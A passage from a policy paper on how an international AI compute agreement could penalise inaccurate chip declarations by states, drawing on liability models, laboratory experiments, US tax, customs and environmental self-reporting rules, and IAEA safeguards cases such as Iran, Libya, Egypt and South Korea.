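States look for their errors under the absolute and negligence rules but not under the other two. The intent rule fails most clearly, and in practice it could do worse than in the table. An audit report would be good evidence of what officials knew, so they might prefer not to have one. A treaty could treat deliberate ignorance as intent, but the accuser would then have to prove that officials had avoided an audit on purpose.

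The unexplained-discrepancy rule fails because a state can wait for inspectors to find an error and then explain it without penalty. The right to explain helps honest states after a false alarm, but it also reduces their reason to check beforehand. Drafters can fix this by penalizing errors that a state explains only after discovery. In this example, a penalty of more than 5 for a late explanation would make an audit worthwhile, as long as self-correction remained unpenalized. The inspectors' own mistakes would have to be exempt, since no audit by the state could prevent them.

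A negligence rule works well here only because the standard of care requires a state to look for errors. If a state could meet the standard by keeping a register and correcting the errors it happened to notice, it could again avoid liability by not looking.

### Two levels of penalty

Several proposals combine a strict duty with a lower penalty for parties that help enforce it. In Oded's version, the penalty depends only on whether a company reports itself. A company that reports itself pays for the harm it caused, while a silent company that is caught pays the sum of the harm and the cost of the case against it, divided by the probability of detection. In his example, pollution causes $1,000 of harm and a case costs the authorities $100. With a 0.2 chance of detection, a silent company would pay $5,500 if caught, or $1,100 on average, so reporting saves it $100 on average.

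This is enough to get a state to report violations it knows about, but it gives the state little reason to search for others. If a penalty of 30 for undisclosed chips reflected a harm of 5.5 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the correction charge would be 5.5. An audit that finds an error half the time would then save the state 0.25 and cost it 1. Oded would consider it right not to audit, because in his model the only benefit of finding a violation is that the authorities save the cost of a case. He sets aside the further harm that an early report might prevent. With undeclared chips, preventing that harm could be most of the benefit, since inspectors can start watching the chips as soon as the state reports them.

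Arlen and Kraakman's preferred regime has a high default penalty and a lower one for companies that monitor and report. A company that does both still pays the harm divided by the probability of detection. If each unregistered cluster in the earlier example causes a harm of 6 and monitoring raises the chance of discovery to 0.4, the lower penalty is 15. The government's expected penalty then equals the full harm of each cluster it fails to prevent, and the higher default penalty makes monitoring worthwhile. The main drawback is that someone has to judge how well the government monitored.

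Pfaff and Sanchirico propose inferring this from evidence that inspectors already have. In their numerical example, the regulator detects 30 percent of violations by companies that investigated themselves and 15 percent of violations by others. Revealing internal documents play a part in 70 percent of the cases against companies that investigated, but only 20 percent of those against the others. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when such documents turn up, and eight times the harm when they don't, both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article prints "one-third", but the sum works only with one and a third.)

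For states, this would mean a lower penalty whenever inspectors found an error with the help of the state's own audit papers. The rule is clever, but it would be hard to defend in a dispute between two governments because the penalty would differ sixfold depending on how inspectors happened to find the chips. A state hiding a cluster could also leave a few audit papers where inspectors were likely to see them, to reduce its penalty if the cluster were found.

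### A duty to audit

An agreement could require audits. With a correction charge of 5, auditing leaves the state 0.5 worse off than not looking, so a penalty above 0.5 for skipping the audit would be enough to make auditing the better choice. The verifying body can check whether an audit took place much more easily than whether every register is right.

The quality of an audit is harder to observe. Oded warns of "window dressing", where a company adopts a compliance program that looks effective but costs less than a real one. If a sham audit costs 0.2 and finds nothing, the state's expected cost is 3.2, compared with 3.5 for a real audit. An intent rule would make the sham even more attractive, because the errors it missed would cost the state nothing.

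A surcharge for errors that an ordinary audit would have found could make up the difference. Pfaff and Sanchirico call a similar idea "inverse negligence". They would raise the fine for damage that a company would have repaired if it had known about it, so that the company pays for its ignorance. In the chip example, a surcharge of more than 3 on top of the penalty of 30 makes the real audit cheaper than the sham. Inspectors would only have to decide whether a competent auditor would have found the chips, not what officials did or knew. The decision is easy for a hall next to a declared one and harder for forty chips in a garage. Inspectors could also recount a random sample of racks soon after each audit, and a state would have to explain why its audits kept missing what the recounts found.

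### Free correction and rising charges

Allowing free correction within a set period, such as the first thirty days after each register, would make audits worthwhile in the main example, because an audit during that period costs 1 in total and saves 3. Such a period would also suit ordinary bookkeeping, since late shipping papers and corrected sums tend to arrive in the weeks after a deadline.

The charge that applies from day 31, after the free period ends, matters just as much. If any admission then brings the full penalty of 30, a state that finds an error that day will stay silent, possibly for years. The charge should therefore rise only to a moderate level, and stay below 4 if states are to keep looking for errors.

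The period could also begin when the state discovers the error. The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, as Pfaff and Sanchirico described it, required companies to disclose a violation within ten days of finding it. Starting at discovery is fairer for old errors, but inspectors can't easily tell when a government learned of a mistake, and a dishonest government could always claim it had only just found out. A period that starts with the register avoids this problem.

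States might submit careless registers and rely on correcting them later. A rising charge for repeated corrections would discourage this, but the states with the worst records would be the first to stop disclosing errors. Suppose the first correction in two years is free, the second carries a charge of 2, the third 4 and the fourth 6. By the third correction, the state no longer has a reason to audit, and by the fourth it no longer gains by disclosing errors it already knows about.

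The schedule also affects earlier decisions. A state that expects to find one more error within the two years knows that a free correction today will raise the charge for the next one to 2. To limit this effect, the agreement could cap the charge at, say, 3, and count all errors with a common cause as one. A wrong conversion table at forty sites would then count as a single correction. An error that recurs from the same cause is a better reason for a higher charge, because it suggests the state didn't fix the problem.

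Inspecting states more often because they file frequent corrections would also punish candor. In the version of Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of violation, enforcers most often examine those who report nothing, and never examine those who report the worst violation, since they have nothing worse to hide. This wouldn't carry over fully to chips, because a state that admits a large error at one site may have another elsewhere. Pfaff and Sanchirico expect some companies to disclose minor harms to keep serious ones from being discovered. If a small correction lowered the chance that inspectors find a hidden cluster from 0.6 to 0.4, it would save a cheating state 6 in expected penalties, well above a charge of 3. A correction should therefore not reduce inspections at a state's other sites.

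### Corrections just before discovery

The most serious objection to a low penalty for corrections is that a state could hide chips, use them, and "correct" its declaration only when discovery is near. In the earlier example, hiding chips brings a gain of 10 and an expected penalty of 18. Suppose the penalty is only 3 if the state corrects its declaration just before inspectors find the chips. If it is warned in time to do so in half of these cases, its expected penalty drops to 9.9, slightly less than the gain from hiding the chips.

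Kaplow and Shavell's formula suggests that the charge for self-reporting must rise with the chance of detection to leave deterrence unchanged. The charge can be 6 when that chance is 0.2, but should be 27 when inspectors have enough evidence to make it 0.9. Similarly, a person who confesses soon after a crime, when the police know little, should get a much larger discount than one who confesses in the face of strong evidence.

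Applying this directly would be awkward, because a verifying body that quoted a charge of 27 for a particular site would reveal to the state how much it knew. A fixed cutoff reveals less. For example, the discount could end when the verifying body first asks about the site or announces an inspection there. A state might still learn of the suspicion earlier, through a leak or by noticing that a foreign satellite has begun to pass over the building more often.

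The charge could instead depend on how much time has passed since the last inspection. ESMT Berlin, a business school, describes a model by a researcher named Sun in which only the company knows at first that a violation has happened. Regulators inspect periodically and reward early disclosure. The reward falls every day after an inspection, at a rate that matches what the company gains by waiting, until it reaches zero at the next inspection and returns to its starting level.

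For chips, a correction charge that rises between inspections would have the same effect. If hidden chips bring a steady gain of 10 a year, they bring about 2.5 a quarter. If inspections were quarterly and the charge rose from 1 to 3.5 between them, a state that hid chips for the whole quarter and corrected on the last day would have a net loss of 1. The charge would also stay below 4, so honest states would still have a reason to audit. This works less well for training runs, whose value arrives all at once. A state that finished a forbidden run within the quarter could gain 10 and pay at most 3.5.

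Timing alone also can't separate cheats from honest states. A government preparing for an inspection will check its records, so honest corrections should cluster just before inspections too. It would be unwise to treat every late correction as an admission of cheating, or to take the whole discount away from states that check late.

How the chips were used before the state corrected its declaration is better evidence of whether the error was honest. The agreement could reduce the penalty only if the state opens the site, hands over the chips' usage logs and lets inspectors question the staff. The reduction would apply only to the inaccurate declaration, so a forbidden training run would still carry the full penalty. An operator that had forgotten to declare a hall of chips could probably show months of ordinary customer work. A state that had used the chips for a secret run would have to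 forge those records and risk inspectors detecting the forgery.

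## Experiments and domestic records of error reporting

In the models so far, whoever makes a mistake weighs the consequences of admitting it against the risk of discovery. Economists have tested this on students, using small sums of money, and American agencies have applied versions of all four rules to taxpayers, importers and companies for decades. The experiments are better evidence of cause, because the experimenters set the rules and could compare how people behaved under each. The agencies deal with people who have much more at stake, but their records rarely show whether a rule changed anyone's behavior.

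### Strict liability and negligence in the laboratory

Strict liability and negligence worked about equally well in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) gave each player 40 units of money. In every round, a player had a 5 percent chance of causing an accident and could pay 1 unit to cut that chance to 1 percent. An accident wiped out the savings of another student, who owned 30 or 50 units. Without liability, the victim bore the loss. Under strict liability, the player had to compensate the victim as far as the player's money allowed. Under negligence, players owed compensation only if they had not paid for safety in that round.

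Players paid for safety 50 percent of the time without liability, 66 percent under strict liability and 70 percent under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules could easily be chance, but both rates are clearly higher than the rate without liability. In theory, the rates should have been 0 percent without liability and 100 percent with it. Many players may have paid without liability because they cared about their victims. With liability, some players skipped a precaution that would have saved them slightly more than it cost. If the victim owned 30 units, the precaution cost a strictly liable player 1 unit and saved 1.2 on average.

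Liability mainly affected players who described themselves as selfish. Without liability, they paid for safety less often than the other players, but this difference disappeared under either liability rule.

*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) had earlier found that strict liability and negligence were not equivalent. According to Angelova and colleagues, players under negligence kept to the required level of care through 35 rounds, as long as it wasn't far above the socially best level. Under strict liability, they took too much care at first and too little toward the end. Thirty-five quarterly registers would take almost nine years, so a state under a strict duty might audit thoroughly at first and grow lax after a few years without a discrepancy. The Jena players made at most ten decisions, which may be too few to reveal such a decline. The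 experiments also differed in that Kornhauser and Schotter's had no real victims and let players choose from a range of care levels.

The Jena experiment can't show how well a negligence rule works when the judge is often wrong, because the computer always had a correct record of whether a player had paid for safety. A verifying body would have to find out how carefully a government had counted its chips.

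A difference between the rules also appeared when enforcement was weak. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, had 196 participants in Quebec and Strasbourg play in groups of four. In each round, a player could take a safe 6 units or a larger sum, set at random at 14, 16, 20 or 22. Taking the larger sum cost the other three players 12 units in total, so the group did better than with the safe option only if the sum was 20 or 22. A player who took the larger sum always owed the others 12 units under strict liability, but under negligence owed them only if the sum was 14 or 16. In half of the sessions with liability, players had only a 50 percent chance of having to pay what they owed.

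With no liability, players took the larger sum 88 percent of the time when it was 14 and 97 percent of the time when it was 16. The table gives the same shares under the two liability rules.

| Rule | Chance of having to pay | Took 14 | Took 16 | Took 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | 10% | 18% | 83% |
| Negligence | 100% | 15% | 15% | 94% |
| Strict liability | 50% | 42% | 64% | 84% |
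| Negligence | 50% | 54% | 75% | 99% |

Both rules prevented most of the harmful choices when players were sure to pay, but strict liability prevented more of them when players had an even chance of escaping payment. A purely selfish player would have taken the money in all of these weakly enforced cases, since the expected payment was 6 and the extra gain was at least 8. The rules therefore had some effect on players beyond that of the expected payment.

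Strict liability also discouraged players from making useful choices. Taking 20 and repaying 12 left a player with 8, more than the safe 6, yet about one in six declined. A state under a strict duty might similarly delay replacing old chips, because every delivery is another chance to miscount.

Deffains and colleagues gave strict liability and fault-based rules the same chance of enforcement. The experiment therefore leaves out the main disadvantage of fault-based rules in the earlier chip example, which was a lower chance of punishment. Strict liability still deterred more harm when enforcement was weak.

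Players could also send each other disapproval points. Deffains and Fluet's earlier model implies that a finding of fault should carry more stigma than a strict breach. In the experiment, players mostly disapproved of anyone they believed had caused harm, whether or not the group had gained from it. When enforcement was certain, players held strictly liable received about as many points as players found negligent, although only the negligent players had certainly done more harm than good. If governments react like these players, a breach of a strict duty could damage an honest state's reputation almost as much as a finding of carelessness. However, governments know far more about each other than anonymous players whose groups changed every round.

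### Reporting one's own accidents

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested how much a lower penalty encourages people to report themselves. In the experiment, 180 students at the University of Massachusetts chose how likely they were to have an accident, and riskier choices earned more. A student who did not report an accident had a 60 percent chance of being inspected and fined $2.50, so staying silent cost $1.50 on average.

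Each student played seven versions of this task. The first had no reporting option. In the other six, students could commit to reporting any accident in return for a lower charge, and in three of these they had to pay 20 cents to learn whether they'd had one. The table shows how many students chose to report and the estimated number of accidents among all 180 students. The last column is the difference between the previous two, calculated before rounding.

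| Charge for reporting | Cost of finding out | Students who chose to report | Accidents | Accidents the authority learns of | Accidents that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting option | None | None | 92 | 55 | 37 |
| $2.35 | None | 38 | 83 | 58 | 25 |
| $1.50 | None | 79 | 91 | 72 | 19 |
| $0.97 | None | 117 | 112 | 98 | 13 |
| $1.50 | $0.20 | 66 | 86 | 67 | 19 |
| $0.97 | $0.20 | 94 | 99 | 83 | 16 |
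| $0.60 | $0.20 | 134 | 119 | 109 | 9 |

When the charge was $1.50 and finding out cost nothing, the number of accidents stayed about the same as without the reporting option, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts, and the number of hidden accidents fell by almost half. When the charge fell to 97 cents, many more students reported, but they also took less care. There were 22 percent more accidents than without the reporting option, but 13 stayed hidden, compared with 37.

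A low charge for correcting errors could therefore lead to more errors in the declarations a verifying body receives, but leave fewer of them undiscovered. This tradeoff looks worse if the chips could have completed a forbidden training run before the error is corrected.

Fewer students chose to report when they had to pay to look for an accident, as the audit model in the previous section would suggest. The 20-cent cost of looking reduced the number who chose to report from 79 to 66 at a charge of $1.50, and from 117 to 94 at 97 cents. No charge led all the students to make the same choice. At $2.35, 38 chose to report although silence was cheaper on average, and at 97 cents, 63 stayed silent although reporting was cheaper, even when looking was free.

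Murphy and Stranlund varied the order of the six reporting versions, so practice or fatigue probably doesn't explain the differences between them. The comparison with the first version is a little weaker because every student played it first. The stakes were also low, with students earning about $15 each on top of a $5 fee.

The form of the report also matters. Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, randomly divided 115 participants at the University of Queensland into two groups. In the voluntary group, a player who had an accident could choose to report it or stay silent. In the compulsory group, the player had to file a report stating either "I had an accident" or "I did not have an accident". In both groups, reporting an accident cost $12, while hiding it through silence or a lie brought a $15 fine half the time, so hiding it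 saved $4.50 on average.

Players reported 20 percent of accidents in the compulsory group and 10 percent in the voluntary group. In a simple comparison, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it remained when Friesen and Gangadharan accounted for age, attitude to risk and other traits. Almost half of all players never reported an accident. Only five reported every accident, and all five were in the compulsory group.

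Before the main task, Friesen and Gangadharan let the players pay themselves for solving puzzles, with no apparent way for anyone to check. A third took more than they had earned. In the main task, these players reported 5 percent of accidents when reporting was voluntary and 18 percent when it was compulsory. For players who had paid themselves honestly, the increase was smaller, from 13 to 21 percent, and could be due to chance.

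Drafters could easily use this by adding to each quarterly register a signed statement that the government knows of no error in earlier registers. An official who had found a forgotten hall would then have to lie to conceal it, rather than just keep quiet. The wording alone would probably achieve little, since players in the compulsory group still lied about 80 percent of their accidents when lying paid. Officials may also feel less personal guilt about lying for a government than students do about lying for $4.50.

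Allowing self-reports may have made people more careless here as well. Players chose the riskiest setting 23 percent of the time in the first ten rounds, which had no reporting option, and 33 percent of the time in the later rounds, although reporting was expensive. The reporting rounds always came second, so players may just have become bolder with practice.

### Tax penalties

American tax law has a version of each of the four rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*, taxpayers who underpay through negligence owe the missing tax plus a penalty of 20 percent of it. The same penalty applies to a "substantial" understatement, whatever its cause. Under the main defense, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6664 Definitions and special rules*, taxpayers owe no penalty if they had a reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith. For fraud, section 6663 sets the penalty at 75 percent.

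| Error | Penalty on the underpaid tax | Way to avoid the penalty | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 20% | Show reasonable cause and good faith | Negligence |
| Substantial understatement | 20% | Show reasonable cause and good faith | Negligence, with the burden on the taxpayer |
| Large error in prices between related companies | 20%, or 40% if the error is very large | Produce records that justify the prices within 30 days | Unexplained-discrepancy |
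| Transaction without economic substance | 20%, or 40% if undisclosed | None | Absolute |
| Fraud | 75% | The government fails to prove fraud | Intent |

Suppose someone owes $100,000 in tax and reports $80,000. The $20,000 gap counts as substantial, so the penalty is $4,000 unless the taxpayer has a good excuse. If the gap comes from an undisclosed transaction without economic substance, which is roughly one that achieves nothing apart from saving tax, the penalty is $8,000 whatever the excuse. If the gap comes from fraud, the penalty is $15,000.

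A reasonable-cause defense would be easy to abuse in such transactions, because the buyer of a tax scheme can often buy a lawyer's opinion that it is legal. This may be why Congress ruled the defense out. It did the same for certain inflated deductions for conservation gifts. Treaty drafters could also rule out the defense for the discrepancies that are easiest to stage. For example, a state could lose the right to blame a contractor if inspectors find undeclared chips that are networked and running.

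The US tax rule on prices between related companies is a good model for an unexplained-discrepancy rule. A multinational can shift profits abroad by having one subsidiary overcharge another. If the Internal Revenue Service corrects such prices by a large enough amount, the company can generally avoid a penalty only if it used a reasonable method, already had records justifying its prices when it filed the return, and hands them over within 30 days of a request. A compute agreement could similarly accept shipping papers and inventory logs only if they existed on the reporting date. This would exclude records written after inspectors began asking questions, though not records a state had forged in advance.

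The threshold for a substantial understatement works like an error margin. For most individuals it is 10 percent of the correct tax or $5,000, whichever is greater, so that a small taxpayer doesn't owe a penalty for a trivial mistake. For most corporations it is also 10 percent, with a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of $10 million, so a corporation that owes $1 billion has a margin of only 1 percent. A chip register could combine a percentage with fixed limits in the same way.

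Tax law also has a fixed cutoff for self-correction, like the one suggested for chips in the previous section. Disclosing a transaction that lacks economic substance cuts the penalty from 40 to 20 percent, but an amended return doesn't count as disclosure if the taxpayer files it after the IRS first contacts them about an examination.

None of this proves that the penalties work. With a 20 percent penalty, a purely selfish taxpayer should cheat unless the chance of detection is above 83 percent. With a 75 percent penalty, the chance of detection and proof would have to be above 57 percent to deter them. Yet Americans pay about 85 percent of their taxes voluntarily and on time, according to *Civil Penalty Administration* (2024), a report by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office within the IRS that represents taxpayers. Employers withhold much of this tax and report wages to the IRS, which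 leaves many people little chance to cheat. Supply records from chip makers could make it similarly hard to cheat on compute declarations, whether the duty of accuracy is strict or fault-based.

The same office compared sole proprietors who had received accuracy penalties with similar ones who had not. The penalized group complied no better afterward, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Research Studies*. The comparison can't fully establish cause, since the IRS may have penalized people who differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. It also can't show whether the threat of a penalty deters people, because both groups faced the same threat. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that penalizing taxpayers for one mistake makes them more careful next time.

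Tax Notes reports that another study, from the office's 2018 annual report, found that raising the penalty for substantial understatements or lowering its threshold would do little to improve compliance. The threshold might still affect how large an understatement people risk. A published error margin could likewise influence how much states understate.

Administering the penalties fairly is hard even for a large agency. The IRS imposed almost 46 million civil penalties in fiscal year 2023, worth almost $66 billion, though many types of penalty, such as those for filing or paying late, don't concern inaccuracy. The Taxpayer Advocate Service accuses the agency of habitually penalizing taxpayers before considering their explanations. Taxpayers have no right to be heard before the IRS imposes some penalties, and the office argues that this discourages compliance. The office exists to take the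 taxpayers' side, so its judgment isn't neutral. Still, a verifying body would also have to choose whether to consider a state's explanation before announcing a breach. If it announced the breach first, an honest state would suffer much of the damage even if it later cleared its name.

### Customs and export controls

American customs law distinguishes more degrees of fault. Section 592 of the Tariff Act penalizes importers for material false statements and omissions, but it excuses clerical errors and mistakes of fact unless they are part of a pattern of negligence. A computer system's repetition of the same clerical error does not by itself count as such a pattern. This is a precedent for treating errors in chip declarations that share a cause as a single error.

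If an error deprives the government of $100,000 in duties, the maximum penalty is generally $200,000 for negligence and $400,000 for gross negligence. For fraud, it is the full domestic value of the goods. An importer who discloses the violation in time and pays the missing duties owes only interest in addition, or a penalty equal to the duties if the violation was fraudulent. Disclosure is in time if the importer makes it before a formal investigation begins or before learning of one. An importer who discloses after an investigation has begun must prove that they did not know of it.

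The burden of proof also changes with the degree of fault. In court, the government must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence. For negligence, it only has to prove that the false statement occurred, and the importer must then show that negligence didn't cause it. A compute agreement could divide the burden the same way. The verifying body would have to prove the discrepancy, the state would have to prove that it had taken care, and anyone who alleged a hidden cluster would need strong evidence of intent. The statute is evidence that such a system can operate, but not that it reduces importers' mistakes.

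Export controls on AI chips are closer to the subject and stricter. The Commerce Department can impose civil fines on exporters without proving that they knew of a violation or were careless, while a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. Companies that disclose their own violations can expect lower fines. In 2024, the department also made it an aggravating factor for a company to deliberately choose not to disclose a significant violation. This combines a strict duty with lower penalties for self-correction, much like the two-level penalties in the models. But successful chip smuggling goes unrecorded, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of the number of violations.

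### Pollution and air traffic

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers large penalty reductions to companies that report their own violations. According to the legal website FindLaw, a company that finds a violation through an audit or a compliance system, and meets the other conditions, can avoid the whole punitive part of the penalty. If it finds the violation another way, that part can still be cut by up to 75 percent. The EPA also does not ask for the audit report.

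Murphy and Stranlund summarize two early studies of this policy. Stafford found in 2005 that the EPA's policy and similar state policies had improved compliance at hazardous waste facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in 2004 that the policy had encouraged companies to look for violations and disclose them, but that the disclosed violations were minor compared with those the EPA uncovered itself.

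These findings are compatible, but Stafford's concerns the number of errors, while Pfaff and Sanchirico's concerns the number and seriousness of reports. The policy could not be assigned at random in either study. Researchers can compare states that adopted a policy with states that didn't, but a state might adopt one because its companies were already improving. They can also compare disclosed violations with those that inspectors found, but inspectors may choose facilities where they expect serious problems, which could explain some of the difference that Pfaff and Sanchirico observed. A verifying body should still expect mostly small self-corrections, and shouldn't conclude from them that no large errors remain.

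In Boston College's *Is Voluntary Disclosure a Signal of Effective Self-Policing?*, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied facilities under the Clean Air Act. They found that regulators treated voluntary disclosure as a sign that a company polices itself well, and shifted their attention away from companies that disclosed violations. They also found that these companies' compliance and environmental performance improved.

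This supports trusting companies that disclose, but these companies had volunteered. A manager who decides to clean up a plant may both report an old violation and install better equipment, in which case the report didn't cause the improvement.

The largest increase in reports was in aviation. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers and pilots from punishment for errors they reported, and kept their reports confidential. Failing to report remained punishable, and the protection didn't cover accidents or deliberate sabotage. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, counted 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

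There was no comparison group, but air traffic can't have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so the new system almost certainly caused most of the increase. Immunity, confidentiality and the duty to report were all introduced together, so their effects can't be separated using these figures. The figures also don't show whether controllers made fewer errors. Most of the new reports very probably concerned the kinds of mistakes that had always happened but that controllers hadn't reported.

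Denmark was strict about reporting errors but lenient about the errors themselves. An agreement on compute could do the same by waiving the penalty for a state that reported a data hall it had forgotten to declare, and imposing the full penalty on a state that knew of the omission and stayed silent. To impose that penalty, however, the other parties would need evidence of what the state knew, as they would under a rule based on intent.

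### Few cases and no court

The Danish experience applies better to the people who prepare a declaration than to the government that makes it. A controller who reports a near miss fears losing a job or a license, while a government fears sanctions and the loss of a military advantage. No one can promise the government confidentiality, because declarations are meant to inform its rivals. The clerk who notices the missing hall may fear a superior more than the verifying body. An agreement could require each state to protect employees who report such errors, whichever of the four rules applies to the state itself.

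The experiments have a related weakness, because each student decided alone and kept the winnings. In a government, an official pays for an audit, a minister decides whether to disclose its result, and taxpayers bear any fine. The direction of the effects probably carries over, since a ministry also has less reason to report an error when reporting becomes more expensive, but the sizes do not. The difference of 4 percentage points between strict liability and negligence among students in Jena cannot be used to estimate how many chips a state will overlook.

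Tax and customs authorities can also demand a company's books, and courts settle disputes. Over many cases, judges and officials work out what counts as reasonable care, so a taxpayer's lawyer can usually predict the result. A new verifying body would have no past decisions to rely on. Its first negligence case might well involve a major power and set the standard for all later ones.

The small number of cases also makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose one rule leads to errors beyond the margin in 10 percent of registers and another in 5 percent. Researchers would need about 430 registers under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. Twenty states filing every quarter would produce 80 registers a year, so the comparison would take almost eleven years. In practice it would take longer, because successive registers from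 the same state tend to contain the same mistakes.

Counting individual sites would give much more data, provided that inspectors recounted some of them at random. If self-corrections tripled after a rule change, the parties could check whether the recounts found fewer unreported errors. Without random recounts, a rise in self-corrections could mean that states had become more honest, more careless or both.

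## How arms control has treated wrong declarations

Governments have declared nuclear material to the IAEA for more than half a century. Some of their declarations were wrong, but few of the errors became public cases. Carlson's *IAEA safeguards* (2022) lists six states that the agency's 35-member Board of Governors had found in "non-compliance": Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The agency's staff resolved other, less serious cases without the Board.

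### Acting without proof of intent

The IAEA's inspections and accounting rules are usually called "safeguards". A 1972 document, INFCIRC/153, is the model for its full-scope safeguards agreements with states. Under paragraph 19, the Board may act if the agency is "not able to verify" that a state diverted none of its nuclear material to weapons, so no one has to prove that the state cheated. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have given, and it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. A state can take most disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute about this finding.

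The drafters doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. According to Carlson, who relies on a review of the negotiations by American participants, the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act when suspicion remained after the agency had done all it could. States also wanted protection against "trivial" issues. The right to explain gives them some, but a state that doesn't use it gives the Board a further reason to act.

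It is less clear how much suspicion is enough. An agency that sees a 20 percent chance of diversion is literally not able to verify that there was none. Carlson thinks the evidence should make diversion more likely than not, the usual standard in international fact-finding, and that the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. But he would presume that undeclared material may be part of a plan to divert it, so the state would have to show otherwise.

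Paragraph 19 is closer to the unexplained-discrepancy rule than to the other three rules for compute declarations, but it has no deadline. It also depends less on whether a declaration was accurate than on what the state did with the material. Under a similar clause for compute, the test would be whether inspectors could rule out a forbidden use of the missing 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state that found the chips in a forgotten hall would still have to show what they had been running.

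The agency doesn't apply the words literally. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant left a lot of nuclear material where inspectors couldn't reach it, but the agency still concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, a history of the agency's cases, Findlay (2015) objects that this conclusion doesn't follow from the agency's own logic. The conclusion was still sensible, because everyone knew why inspectors couldn't reach the material. By the end of 2014, they had re-verified about 80 percent of the material that had been on the site.

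Small errors rarely reach the Board. In the agency's glossary, an inconsistency in the records is a "discrepancy", or an "anomaly" if it involves at least one "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount needed for a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). A compute agreement could similarly define a significant quantity as the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run between two registers.

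### The argument over intent

Even if the Board doesn't need proof of intent, governments have argued about intent for decades, mainly because of what follows a finding of non-compliance. Under the IAEA's founding statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Governments are reluctant to report a state that they think was merely careless, so they ask about its motives before they call it non-compliant.

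In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, Acton (2009) objected that IAEA inspectors do not and cannot assess a state's intentions. He argued that emphasizing intent leads to unresolvable disputes about ambiguous activities, which make decisive action less likely and weaken the whole regime.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) proposed that any special report to the IAEA Board about a single state should count as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly stated otherwise. Goldschmidt, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards department during several of the disputed cases, argued that prolonged failures to declare material are non-compliance even if nobody proves they were deliberate. To keep this from being too harsh, he would separate the finding from the penalty. The Board could inform the Security Council "for information purposes only", as it had done with Libya.

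Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, replied in *Defining Noncompliance* that the statute requires the Board to use its judgment, and that sending every breach to the Security Council would trivialize non-compliance. He still calls the failure to declare material the "smoking gun" and would not wait for proof of a weapons program. To tell whether a failure was inadvertent, he would look for lies and concealment, and ask whether the material or activity could help to make a bomb.

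Inspectors can observe all of these things, which partly answers Acton. But the same conduct can have more than one explanation. Before an inspection in 2003, Iran repainted and retiled rooms at a workshop called Kalaye Electric, according to an American official whom Findlay cites. Egypt delayed an inspection to clean up too. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, understood that the Egyptians had literally wanted to clean the place because its state embarrassed them.

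In practice, the Board has taken motives into account. Peter Jenkins, a former British representative on it, identified five features shared by the cases it found serious enough to report. As Findlay recounts, three of them concern the state's intent: a policy of concealment, evidence that the omission was deliberate, and grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make weapons. States thus had a strict duty to declare their material, but the Board used something closer to a fault-based test before it called a state non-compliant.

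In November 2003, the agency's lawyers advised that the Board could act without finding non-compliance and had discretion over whether to report such a finding. Carlson disagrees in a later paper, reading the "may" in paragraph 19 as letting the Board act on suspicion, but not withhold a finding of non-compliance. The agency's staff stopped using the term "non-compliance" and wrote instead that Iran had breached its "obligation to comply". Goldschmidt sees no difference between the two phrases, but Iran later argued that its referral had no legal basis because inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance".

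In a paper for a 2010 treaty conference, Acton (2009) also suggested that states agree to presume that the most serious cases of deliberate non-compliance violate the ban on making nuclear weapons. This resembles the assumption in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues that large unauthorized training runs aim at superintelligence. However, because Acton's presumption covers only deliberate non-compliance, someone would still have to judge intent before it applied.

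### Four confessions and discoveries

The Board's handling of four states between 2003 and 2006 shows how much discretion it had.

| State | What it had not declared | Its explanation | How the error came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, with about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from the best-known one | Scientists had acted without the government's knowledge | The state reported it | "Serious concern", but no finding |
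| Egypt | 67 kg of a uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal, other materials, and work in several laboratories | Its duties for small research quantities were unclear | Agency staff read scientific papers | "A matter of concern", but no finding |
| Iran | An enrichment program, and experiments with over 800 kg of uranium compounds and metal | Sanctions had forced it to work in secret | Outside allegations | Finding after 22 months, then the Security Council |
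| Libya | An enrichment effort of more than ten years, and documents on weapon design | None, since it admitted the program | The state announced it | Finding, reported for information only |

South Korea's self-correction was less spontaneous than it looks in the table. A protocol it had signed in 1999, giving inspectors wider access, entered into force in February 2004. The government reported the enrichment experiment that August, along with its first declaration under the protocol, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). Inspectors had asked to visit the laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003, and South Korea had refused. The August report also omitted earlier uranium conversion, which the government disclosed only during the inspections that followed, and another enrichment experiment, which it described only after the agency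 asked about it.

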